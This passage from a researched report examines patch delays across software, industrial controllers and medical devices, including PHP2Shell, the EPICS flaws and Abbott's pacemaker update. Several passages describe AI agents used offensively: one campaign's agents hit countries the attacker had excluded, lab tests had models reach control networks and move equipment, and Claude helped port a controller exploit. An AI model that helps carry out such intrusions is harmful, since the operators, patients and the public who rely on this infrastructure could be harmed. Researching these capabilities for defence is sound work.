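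How much the AI contributed is less clear. GreyNoise attributes the speed and scale to it, and the speed of the main campaign would be hard to explain without a lot of automation. But no one has compared the AI with a skilled human team, which might also have written the exploit within a few days, and ordinary scanning programs could already attack hundreds of machines at once. The AI also made mistakes that a careful criminal would have avoided. The attacker had listed 28 countries to leave alone, including Russia and China, but the agents attacked organisations in several of them.

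### PHP2Shell

Attackers can also start before a patch exists. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. Researchers found the flaws in August 2026 with help from an OpenAI project, and PHP's developers planned to publish the details and the patches together on 21 October.

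On 20 October, somebody posted information about the still-secret flaws on an internet forum (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna were among those that took websites offline until they could patch them. This protected the sites while no patch was available, but users lost access to them.

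Amazon's CJ Moses reported that one of the company's decoy machines received an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon runs a worldwide network of these machines to record attacks. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, and nobody has explained how the sender already knew about the flaws.

Several other attackers tried exploits on Amazon's decoys in the early hours of 21 October, about 12 hours before the patches were due. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and then millions.

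Few of the attempted attacks seem to have worked. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts but only two successes against its own deliberately vulnerable machines, both from the same address. The first success came on 28 October, a week after the patches. Most of the early exploits were probably unreliable, which gave owners several more days to patch than the number of attempts suggests. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account of late October. But the extra days were not enough for everyone, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

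Poireault reported nothing to suggest that AI wrote the exploits, and their early appearance does not show that it did. Attackers have long been able to move this fast when a flaw is valuable enough. Scanning for Log4Shell began within two hours in 2021, and Amazon saw attacks on React2Shell within hours of its disclosure, according to Moses. The laboratory tests suggest that attackers may soon be able to exploit many more flaws this quickly, including ones that would not have been worth an expert's time.

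The PHP2Shell flaws affect versions of PHP from the last decade, but the developers patched only version 8.2 and later. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run older versions. Those servers stay vulnerable until their owners move to a patched version, which can mean rewriting parts of the website.

### Faster releases and private fixes

Makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and releasing it to users. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, according to Xiao and colleagues, and Chrome now also updates weekly.

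Suppose developers publish fixes at random times, each fix goes into the next release, and attackers need two days to write an exploit. With a release every 28 days, users would be exposed to a finished exploit for an average of 12 days per fix before they could update. Weekly releases would cut that average to 1.8 days. If attackers needed only 12 hours, as in GLM 5.3's fastest attempt, the average exposure with weekly releases would be three days. In practice, some fixes spend longer in test versions first, and Ament and colleagues recommend moving those to ordinary users more quickly.

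Makers could close this part of the gap by keeping a fix private until the release is ready. Labelling a public fix as an ordinary improvement is no longer enough, since GLM 5.3 picked out the security fixes by itself. But open-source projects rely on outsiders to read and test their code. Fewer people can check a private fix before it reaches users, so incomplete fixes could become more common.

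Secrecy is also harder when several products contain the same code. If one maker releases its fix first, attackers can study it and use the flaw against the other products, which may not have their own fixes for months. To prevent this, all the makers would have to know about the flaw in advance and release their fixes together, but a leak becomes more likely as more people know. PHP's developers kept their patches private until the planned release day, but someone was trying to exploit the flaws four days before then.

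Keeping a fix private until release does not protect people who are slow to install it, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw. The Windows tests show that a capable AI model can do this without the source code. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models can do the same, but they expect these models to improve at it.

They also suggest that makers avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. This makes it harder to assemble a complete attack from public fixes, but it leaves one of the flaws open for longer, and an attacker may already know about it.

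Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of flaws would be a more durable solution than patching them faster. Developers can rewrite important components in programming languages that prevent common kinds of mistake, or add protections that make a whole class of exploits fail. Such protections may partly explain why Epoch's attempts on Chrome failed, although Epoch did not establish the cause. But rewriting old software takes years and doesn't help machines that keep running the old version.

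Weekly releases suit browsers much better than servers. The Australian health agency described earlier allowed four weeks to install each patch. If its software vendors moved to weekly releases, three newer versions could come out before the agency finished installing the first.

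## Industrial control systems

Refineries, power stations, waterworks and factories depend on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes. A hospital can usually find a night within a month or two to restart a server, but an oil refinery may run for several years between full shutdowns, and restarting one of its controllers at the wrong moment could stop production.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the work. They are small, rugged computers in cabinets near the machinery. Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. In a waterworks, it might read the water level in a tank, start a pump when the level gets low and stop the pump before the tank overflows. Operators follow this on screens and can change settings from there, but the controller keeps running even if the screens go blank.

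Each controller runs two kinds of software. The maker supplies the firmware, and the plant's engineers or a contractor write the control program, often in ladder logic, a language modelled on wiring diagrams for electrical relays. A security patch changes the firmware, but the control program must still behave exactly as it did before.

### Why controllers wait for patches

An office computer can restart overnight without anyone noticing, but while an industrial controller restarts, nothing controls the process. Pumps may stop, and valves may move to the position the designers chose for a loss of control. A ten-minute interruption may not matter at a waterworks with full tanks, but it could spoil a batch of chemicals or damage a furnace.

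A faulty update may hurt people by delaying an alarm or changing the order in which valves close, so engineers have to retest the safety functions after a change. Plants keep their equipment for decades. A controller often comes as part of a turbine or a production line, and few owners would replace a turbine just because the controller's maker had stopped writing patches.

Many plants therefore save updates for planned maintenance stops. Suppose a plant stops every T days and needs L days to assess and test a patch. If patches come out at random times, the average wait before the plant installs one is

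L + T/2

If a plant stops once a year and a patch takes 60 days to prepare, the average wait for installation is about 243 days, compared with 144 days in Lohn and Jackson's model. The longest wait is 425 days. At a refinery that stops every four years, the average is more than two years.

If a plant stops once a year, preparing patches 30 days faster would cut the average wait by 30 days. About 8% of patches would be ready for an earlier stop and go in a year sooner, while the plant would install the other 92% on the same day as before. Some plants can avoid waiting for a stop because their controllers come in pairs, so one can run the process while engineers update the other.

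### One update, step by step

Suppose the maker of a waterworks' pump controllers announces a patch for a serious flaw. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives advice on several of the steps that follow. The FBI, CISA and other US agencies wrote the advisory in response to attacks that year.

1. Staff find out which controllers have the flaw. Some are in pumping stations miles away, and without a good inventory somebody may have to drive out and read the version number.
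2. Engineers work out whether the flaw matters in that position and what the update might upset. The agencies recommend a full impact analysis before any defensive change.
3. They check that the new firmware works with the control program, the operators' screens and the software they use to program the controller. The contractor who built the system may also have to approve the change.
4. They try the update on a spare controller, if they have one. A test bench can't reproduce every pump and sensor, so some problems appear only in the real plant.
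5. Operators agree on a time. The agencies advise using planned downtime, but warn that flaws in the KEV catalogue may need attention sooner.
6. On the day, somebody saves a copy of the control program and stores it offline. Operators run the pumps by hand or rely on stored water. An engineer at the cabinet turns a switch from "run" to "program", loads the firmware and checks that the control program is the right one.
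7. Staff test the pumps, alarms and emergency stops, turn the switch back and watch the process for a while. If something is wrong, they go back to the old firmware or fit the spare.

On controllers that have one, the switch in step 6 is good protection because nobody can change the program remotely while it is set to "run". But it also means somebody has to visit the controller to update it, as with the locks in Shevlane and Dafoe's example. Leaving the switch in a position that allows remote updates avoids the visit, but also lets attackers change the program remotely.

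### Insecurity by design

Patching helps only if there is a mistake to fix, and many controllers are insecure by design. They carry out any command that reaches them, without checking who sent it. Modbus, one of the most widely used control protocols, dates from 1979, when commands travelled along a cable inside the plant and only someone already on site could send them. Engineers later carried the same commands over ordinary networks, often without adding a check.

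This is called insecurity by design, because the software is working as intended. It is harder to patch than an ordinary flaw, which the maker can often fix by correcting a few lines. If the maker changed a controller to reject commands without proof of identity, the controller would stop working with every screen and every other controller that could not supply that proof. The owner would have to upgrade or replace them all at the same time, and old hardware may be too weak to run the necessary encryption.

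In June 2022 the security company Forescout published *OT:ICEFALL*, a collection of 56 such weaknesses in products from ten makers, including Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson and Omron. (OT stands for operational technology, meaning computers that run equipment.) Controllers from the Japanese company JTEKT, for example, could be started, stopped and reprogrammed through a protocol that had no way to check who was connected. About 38% of the weaknesses could expose login details, 21% let someone tamper with firmware and 14% let someone run their own code.

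Forescout found that 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification, so buyers could not easily have avoided them by looking for a certificate. Weaknesses like these often had no CVE number, so checking the public catalogue of flaws was not much help either. An owner could therefore install every available patch and still have a controller that anyone on the network could stop.

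### Measurements

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li et al., 2017) used three years of internet scans covering more than 100,000 control devices. Fewer than 30% of the devices moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw becoming public. That is slightly slower than for desktop programs, whose 100-day half-life implies that about 34% of copies are patched after 60 days.

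The share for all control devices was probably lower still. Scans reach only devices connected directly to the internet, and many of these, such as an office block's heating controls, are presumably easier to update than a controller deep inside a refinery. The data are also about ten years old.

Wang and colleagues described the pattern with a variation of the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to predict how customers take up a new product. In the basic version, if F is the share of devices already updated, then

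dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the rate at which owners update because of an outside prompt, such as an advisory, and q measures how much others who have already updated influence them. If q is zero, the model reduces to the simple survival curve from earlier, with S = 1 − F. If q is large, updating starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off, which would make sense if engineers prefer somebody else to try a patch first. Like Lohn and Jackson's installation curve, the basic model leaves out devices that never get the patch.

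More recent figures count advisories, which tell owners about flaws, rather than the devices owners update. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that in 26% of advisories in 2025, the maker offered neither a patch nor a mitigation, which is another protective step such as turning off a feature. The share with no patch is at least 26% and probably higher, because some advisories offer only a mitigation.

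CISA published 508 advisories on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). If Dragos's percentage applied to those, about 130 would have offered owners nothing to install or change. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover the same advisories, and makers sometimes release a patch later.

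Most of the listed flaws are not urgent. Dragos judged that only 2% needed immediate action and that a quarter had the wrong severity score. EmberOT reported confirmed attacks using 29 of the 2,203 flaws from 2024 and 2025 that had high or critical scores. That is 1.3%, very close to VulnCheck's figure for flaws of all kinds.

The true number is probably higher, because many plants keep few records of what happens on their control networks. A count of exploited flaws also leaves out attacks that needed no flaw, a serious omission because the equipment accepts commands from anyone.

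### The 2026 attacks on exposed controllers

Since at least March 2026, hackers linked to Iran have disrupted controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and public bodies. The FBI and CISA reported that a few of these attacks interrupted operations and cost the victims money. The hackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers that owners had left badly configured and exposed to the internet. They copied the control programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and changed what operators saw on their screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. At one site, the altered program let the process continue but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

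Patching would probably have prevented few of these attacks. The agencies called the targeting opportunistic and wrote in July that they were not reporting a new flaw in the products.

Iranian hackers may have exploited an old flaw in Rockwell Automation controllers. SOFX's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian Hackers Targeting Rockwell PLCs* (2026) reported that the hackers used a flaw that agencies had been ordered to patch by 26 March. In April, the FBI and CISA referred owners of the controllers to Rockwell's 2021 guidance on a flaw that lets someone bypass an identity check, but they did not mention that flaw when describing how the hackers got in. Even if the hackers used it, owners had no patch to install, because Rockwell's 2021 remedy was a set of protective measures.

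Updates may have mattered more for the modems that connect remote equipment over mobile networks. In one case the hackers set up remote access on a victim's modems, and the FBI and CISA advise owners to keep modems updated. But the agencies first recommend taking controllers off the public internet and, on controllers that have a switch, setting it to "run". Both steps are usually much easier than a firmware update, although disconnecting a controller can be awkward if a contractor monitors it remotely.

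Cleaning up can take much longer. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices made by Unitronics and replaced their control programs with malicious ones. The agencies were still seeing that malicious code in July 2026. They warn owners to check that a backup doesn't contain the hackers' changes before restoring it.

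### The flaws in EPICS

EPICS is free software that controls particle accelerators, fusion experiments and other large equipment at about 90 projects and sites. In October 2026 CISA disclosed four flaws in it that an autonomous system had found (Kovacs, *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software*, 2026). The system was Cipher, an AI agent from the company Causal Security. It found and verified the flaws in three hours and 49 minutes (Al Bayan, *في أقل من 4 ساعات.. ذكاء اصطناعي يكشف 4 ثغرات في أنظمة*, 2026). It started with no knowledge of EPICS and needed one human instruction along the way, which allowed it to run deeper tests in a safe environment.

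The worst flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could, under some conditions, let an attacker run code on the machines that control the equipment. The other three could crash programs or expose data in memory. Version 7.0.11 fixes all four, and Al Bayan reported no attacks that used them.

The flaws in EPICS were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*). Krell expects vulnerable copies to remain in use long after the fix, because laboratories have to stop their experiments to rebuild a control system and so leave their installations unchanged for years at a time.

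Krell gave no figures, but delays are likely. Argonne National Laboratory's *EPICS 7.0.10*, the page for an earlier release, warns that add-on modules written for older versions may not build without changes, and may not work properly even if they build. The developers recommend thorough testing before using a new release in production. Krell also mentions supported versions of the fix for older releases, which should spare some laboratories part of this work.

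A laboratory that installs EPICS 7.0.11 still has a system that is insecure by design. In 2015, a user whose accelerator was undergoing a security audit asked the EPICS mailing list whether anyone had ever assessed the software's security. Lewis (2015), in *"security audit" of EPICS / Channel Access?*, replied that it was "completely insecure" and that "it was designed that way", for use only on trusted networks. Anyone on the same network as a controller could change any value on it. Lewis was also sure that the code was full of ordinary flaws such as memory errors. All four flaws that Cipher found were already in the code at that time.

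This supports a common objection to counting flaws, that many of them add little to what an intruder could already do. Someone on the control network could change the current in a magnet just by sending the command. The worst flaw did add something, though, because an intruder who can run code on the controlling machine can more easily stay hidden or show operators false readings.

But while the objection makes the flaws less worrying, it offers much less reassurance about risk. If a flaw adds little to an intruder's power, patching it does little to reduce that power, and a fully updated laboratory is almost as exposed to that intruder as one that never updates.

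Removing the underlying weakness is slower. *Epics Security Technical Plan* (2023) describes a two-year project funded by the US Department of Energy to add identity checks and encryption to the newer of the two main EPICS protocols. A secure connection needs support at both ends, so each laboratory has to upgrade both the equipment and the programs that connect to it. According to Krell, the older protocol, Channel Access, still had no cryptographic identity check in October 2026.

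### What limits the damage

Industrial plants have safeguards that offices lack. Engineers design plants expecting controllers to fail sometimes, so a boiler has a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the controller is doing. Mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous action, are as useful during an attack as during a malfunction because they have no software to exploit.

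Many other interlocks are part of a control program, though, and the hackers linked to Iran were able to disable protections like these. More cautious plants put safety functions on separate controllers. In 2017, attackers also reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

Interlocks are also better at preventing explosions than at preventing interruptions, because a safe shutdown still cuts off whatever the plant was supplying. A freezer has no safe state that keeps its contents cold indefinitely. In *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers*, Arghire (2026) reported attacks on fridges and freezers in European supermarkets and blood banks.

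Isolating the control network helps as long as the isolation is real. At many plants, gateways and remote-access equipment sit so close to production networks that intruders meet little resistance, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. Dragos investigated break-ins at American electricity and water utilities in which one group exploited flaws in products from Ivanti, a maker of remote-access equipment. This group passes its access to another that goes deeper into control systems. Patching a gateway promptly may therefore protect a plant more than patching the controllers behind it, and it seldom requires stopping the process.

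Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025, more than two thirds of them manufacturers. Victims often classify these attacks as office incidents because the affected machines run Windows, even when engineers use them to control production. Owners can patch many of these computers more easily than a PLC, so part of the harm to industry is preventable in the way that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

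A last safeguard is that industrial plants are hard to understand, so an intruder who can open any valve still has to know which one matters. Sivesind (2026), summarising Dragos's annual review in *OT/ICS Report*, wrote that this complexity used to give industrial systems some protection, but that attackers are now learning how the physical processes work. In 2025 Dragos saw one group copy configuration files and alarm data to find out which conditions would make a process shut down. Groups like this appear to have state backing and can spend months on a target, so their success is weak evidence that ordinary criminals could do the same.

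The knowledge does not always take long to acquire, however. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two weeks to decipher a single proprietary protocol for *OT:ICEFALL*, though complex systems with several protocols took five to six months.

AI is making this easier. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) described tests in which the consultancy Booz Allen let AI models carry out attacks on equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network,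 they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The same models could do worse in a working plant, where operators might notice the attack and take over by hand.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another test, in which Forescout's researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit for one model of WAGO controller to work on another. The test left the controller permanently inoperable. An attacker who only wanted to stop a pump would have succeeded, though this outcome would be a failure for a spy trying to stay hidden. No patch can revive a controller in that state, so the plant would have to replace it.

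## Medical devices

Infusion pumps, ventilators and scanners are hard to update for many of the same reasons as factory controllers. Some medical devices are also implanted in patients, so installing an update requires an appointment.

### Who can change the software

Hospitals usually can't alter the software on the scanners they own. The manufacturer controls the code and, in the United States, is also responsible for showing that the device still works safely after a change, even when the software came from another company. When Microsoft releases a Windows patch, a hospital can install it on office computers the same week. For an ultrasound machine that runs Windows, it normally waits for the manufacturer to test the patch and allow it. A hospital that installs the patch without waiting may lose its service contract and would be responsible for anything that went wrong.

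Engineers call this testing "validation". For an infusion pump, they would work out which functions the patch could affect, then check that the pump still delivers the right dose, sounds its alarms and switches to its battery when the power fails. They would also test it with the hospital software that sends it instructions, and repeat the original attack to see whether the patch stops it.

The patch then has to reach the device. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, a study of American recalls from 2002 to 2010, found 523 that manufacturers attributed to software. Only 13 of the recall notices mentioned an update that customers could get online. In most of the high-risk recalls, the manufacturer's staff visited the hospital to install the update, or the hospital mailed the device back to the manufacturer.

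Online delivery of updates has since become more common, but it can itself be insecure. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned about the equipment that doctors use to program Medtronic's heart implants. The equipment did not check that its connection was secure before downloading updates (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). Medtronic responded by blocking it from the download network, which left only the older method of having a company representative bring updates on a USB stick.

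### When a patch needs approval

The FDA does not usually need to review changes made to medical devices only to strengthen security. It published a fact sheet explaining this because many people in health care believe it must approve every security patch. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* also reports that the FDA considers security updates routine, but that most manufacturers are still slow to provide them.

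Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the manufacturer should judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. If the remaining risk is acceptably low, it counts as "controlled", and the manufacturer can normally issue a patch without telling the FDA in advance. If the risk is "uncontrolled", the manufacturer has to act as quickly as possible and normally report what it is doing. It can skip the report if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm, and if it warns customers within 30 days, fixes the problem within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about such flaws.

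A change needs regulatory review if it could significantly affect how safely or how well the device works. A security patch that also changed how a pump calculates doses might need review, for example. But for most security patches, validation and installation are more likely to cause delays than regulatory review is.

The best-known medical patch is an exception, which may have helped the belief survive. The FDA did approve Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update, and classed it as a recall, according to iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Although it was called a recall, the update was a corrective action carried out while the pacemaker stayed in the patient.

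### The pacemaker update

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to keep the heart from beating too slowly. Many pacemakers have a radio, so that a doctor can adjust the settings and a home transmitter can pass on readings. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters publicised flaws in devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought a few months later. Muddy Waters stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell, and it had not warned the manufacturer or the FDA.

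The FDA confirmed in a notice quoted by The Washington Times (2017) that someone with commercially available equipment could access a patient's pacemaker. An attacker could run down the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. An attacker using the pacemaker's radio would have to be near the patient because its range is short.

The manufacturer fixed the system in stages. In January 2017 it released a patch for the home transmitter, which installed itself as long as the patient left the transmitter connected. On 29 August, about a year after the flaws became public, it released new firmware for the pacemaker itself. The firmware requires any equipment that tries to communicate with the pacemaker to prove that it has permission. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker.

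The firmware update required a visit to a clinic, where a doctor or technician held a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. The FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit and to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the device's age and what the patient wanted. For patients whose hearts could not manage without pacing, it advised doing the update where a temporary pacemaker and a replacement device were at hand (Fornell, 2017).

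Such precautions made sense because an update can fail. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* gives the failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column of this table shows how many failures those rates would mean among all 465,000 patients.

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected number if everyone updated |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
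| Device loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

According to the American Hospital Association (2017), there were no known cases of an attacker harming a patient through these flaws. Doctors were therefore weighing a small, measurable risk against one that nobody could measure and that might have been smaller or larger.

### Declining a good patch

Suppose that u is the chance that the update disables the pacemaker, and q is the chance that an attacker does so at some point in its remaining life. A failure during the update happens in front of a doctor, so it should do less harm than the same failure on the street. If it does a fraction r of the harm, the update is worthwhile when

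q > r × u

If u is 0.003% and r is one tenth, the update is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is more than about one in 330,000. For a patient who depends completely on the pacemaker and is in a clinic without backup equipment, r might be close to 1, which raises the threshold to about one in 33,000. Both thresholds are very low, but the chance that a stranger will stand near a particular patient and attack the pacemaker is also very low.

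Whether a patient should accept the update also depends on the device's age. A 50-year-old with a new pacemaker would get perhaps ten years of protection from it. An 85-year-old whose battery is due to run out next year would get very little, and the replacement would come with the latest software anyway. The first patient could reasonably accept the update and the second decline it, even though the patch works and is safe for nearly everyone.

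Most devices did not get the update in the first two years. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath* cites a study, apparently Saxon's *Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (2018), in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit and no pacemaker stopped pacing. Abbott estimated in its *Clinical Update* (2019) that about 25% of its active devices had received the update by September 2019. By then the programme included implantable defibrillators, which can shock a dangerously fast heart back to its normal rhythm. Abbott had extended the patch to 11 families of these devices in April 2018 (Mulero, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, 2018).

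At the 100-day half-life for desktop programs, less than 1% of copies would still be unpatched after two years, whereas about 75% of Abbott's devices were. The 75% figure may exaggerate the problem, because "active devices" could include newer ones that already had the secure software when doctors implanted them. It also doesn't measure how many patients refused the update, since some doctors may have advised against it and others may never have mentioned it.

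The update was about as safe as Abbott had expected. Of more than 406,000 updates worldwide, about 130 (0.032%) led to complications, mostly discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 patients needed further surgery, and roughly one had a major problem such as fainting. Abbott and the FDA continued to recommend the update to every eligible patient.

Waiting to update a device has its own risks. Doctors have described a 56-year-old woman whose home transmitter was patched while her defibrillator still had the old firmware. The defibrillator then dropped into backup mode and later gave her several shocks she did not need. This is only one case, but it is a documented injury, and the FDA had no report of an attacker injuring anyone with these devices.

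For defibrillators, the 2018 update also had a medical benefit, which gave patients a good reason to accept it even if they weren't worried about hackers. It made the device vibrate if its battery began to drain abnormally fast, a fault that could leave a patient without a life-saving shock.

The calculation for one patient ignores the possibility that many patients will need the patch at once. If somebody built a cheap, reliable attack, q would rise for every unpatched patient on the same day, and clinics could not see them all that week. A patient who declines the patch can change that decision later, but only if there is still time to get an appointment.

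### Old systems in hospitals

Most hospital equipment is easier to reach than a pacemaker, but it often runs an operating system that is past its end of support, the date after which the maker issues no more fixes. This is mainly because a scanner lasts longer than the version of Windows inside it. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025. A hospital that bought a scanner running it in 2018 and keeps the scanner for 15 years will go without ordinary support for almost eight of them, unless the manufacturer chose a special edition that Microsoft supports for longer.

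Upgrading the operating system is much harder than installing a patch. The new version may need a faster computer, or may not work with the card that connects the computer to the scanner's detectors. The manufacturer would have to write and validate new software for the old machine, and may prefer to sell a new scanner. The old scanner still takes pictures as good as when it was new, so a hospital with a million dollars to spend could reasonably decide that adding a second scanner would help its patients more than replacing the first.

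In 2025 the security company Claroty published an analysis of 2.25 million medical devices at 351 health care organisations. About 9% of the devices, or nearly 600 per organisation on average, had at least one flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, and 99% of the organisations had at least one such device. Only about 1% of the devices had both a flaw that ransomware groups had used and an insecure internet connection, but 89% of the organisations had at least one device with both.

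Like Qualys' figures, Claroty's come from organisations that use its security tools, so they probably underrepresent small hospitals, which may well be worse off. But an attacker can't necessarily reach a vulnerable device or use it to hurt a patient, so the 1% is a better guide to what a hospital should deal with this month.

### The Contec monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor from a Chinese manufacturer that shows a patient's heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned that its firmware contained a fixed internet address belonging to an outside institution. A connected monitor would send patient data to that address and could download and run files from it. Someone in control of the address could therefore have changed the monitor's software or made it show false readings. Other companies sold the same monitor under their own names,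 so some hospitals may not have known they had it.

No working patch existed when the warning came out. Contec had given CISA firmware meant to fix the problem, but CISA found that it still contained the hidden function. The FDA told hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable and turn off its wireless connection. If staff needed to watch patients from another room, the FDA told them to stop using the monitor and find a different one.

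CISA called the function a backdoor. Claroty's researchers also examined the firmware and thought careless design was more likely than a deliberate backdoor, partly because the address also appeared in the product's manual. Hospitals had to respond in much the same way in either case. Disconnecting the monitor from the network removed the outside threat, but nurses at a central desk could no longer see the readings, which took up staff time and may have made patients less safe.

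The FDA said it knew of no injuries or deaths connected with the monitor.

### What section 524B covers

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers to plan for patches before they sell a new "cyber device". A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a device with a USB port may count even if its manufacturer never meant it to go online.

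To get such a device onto the market, the manufacturer has to give the FDA

- a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with patches on a regular schedule and faster ones for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks
- a list of the software components in the device, including open-source ones.

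If manufacturers share these lists with hospitals, the next flaw like Log4Shell should take much less work to handle, because hospitals could look up which devices contain the affected component. The FDA can refuse an application that leaves any of this out, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to comply.

But the law applies when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, so it covers little of the equipment that hospitals already own. It covers an older device only if the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application. If devices last 15 years and hospitals replace them at a steady pace, about a quarter of those in use in December 2026 were bought after the law took effect. The law covers even fewer than that, because manufacturers can keep selling models that the FDA cleared before then. A hospital could buy one of those in 2027 and still be using it in 2042.

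The law also requires manufacturers to make patches available, but it does not require hospitals to install them.

### How much harm attackers have done

The FDA issued 18 warnings about security flaws in medical devices between June 2013 and January 2025. According to Menon, the agency had received no reports of injuries or deaths from any of these flaws. In 2019, for example, the FDA warned that someone could change the settings on certain Medtronic insulin pumps and give the wearer a dangerous dose. No update could fix those pumps, so Medtronic recalled 11 models and patients had to wait for replacements.

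The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare, but it doesn't prove that none have happened. If a patient's pump gives the wrong dose, the doctor will probably suspect a fault or a mistake, and many devices keep no record that would reveal an intruder. The FDA warned in 2020 that an attack on GE Healthcare's monitoring stations might look like normal network traffic. Reports can also be slow to become public. In 2011 a researcher who worked on *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* reported a defibrillator flaw to the FDA, and the report took nine months to appear in the agency's public database.

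Attackers have done far more damage through hospital networks than through medical devices. American health care organisations reported 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). Ransomware also interrupts treatment, as WannaCry did in England, and researchers have linked some deaths to such interruptions.

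Money probably explains most of the difference. A criminal can lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, but would gain little by interfering with one patient's pump and would risk a murder charge. This reason does not apply to someone who wants to kill a particular person, or to a state at war.

Attacks on devices and attacks on networks also overlap more than the statistics show. A scanner becomes nearly useless if ransomware locks the server that stores its images, even if the scanner itself is untouched. An intruder can also use a poorly protected device to reach the rest of the network. In both cases, network security matters at least as much as a patch for the device.

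### Help for hospitals

Two American programmes are aimed at equipment that section 524B does not cover. In May 2024 ARPA-H, the government's agency for ambitious health research, announced UPGRADE, with more than $50 million to develop software that would protect all the devices in a hospital. The software would look for flaws, obtain or write a fix, and test it on a detailed virtual copy of the hospital's equipment before installing it. The aim is to install a fix within days of finding a flaw.

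This would address several of the delays described earlier, because a hospital could see what a patch would disrupt without taking a real machine out of use. The virtual copies would have to be very accurate, though. A copy that behaves like an infusion pump in 99 situations out of 100 could miss the one in which the patched pump fails to sound an alarm. Manufacturers would also have to accept a fix written by someone else, or hospitals would have to take responsibility for it.

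The other programme is more immediate and much smaller. On 26 October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the US health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Technology companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, will provide free help. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the project would defend hospital networks, supply backup devices so that hospitals can continue critical care after an attack, and find and replace high-risk and outdated devices.

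Replacing devices would help most with those that nobody can patch, but it is the most expensive of these aims. The companies that Starks names mostly sell software, networking and security services, so they are better placed to protect a network than to supply a new scanner. Muoio (2026) reports in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* that the pilot will also test technology for use across the country.

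Free help does not always reach the hospitals that need it. Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House's free cyber* (2024) reported that only about 350 of some 1,800 small and rural hospitals were using an earlier White House programme of free and cheap security services. A hospital with one or two IT staff may not have time to set up even a free tool.

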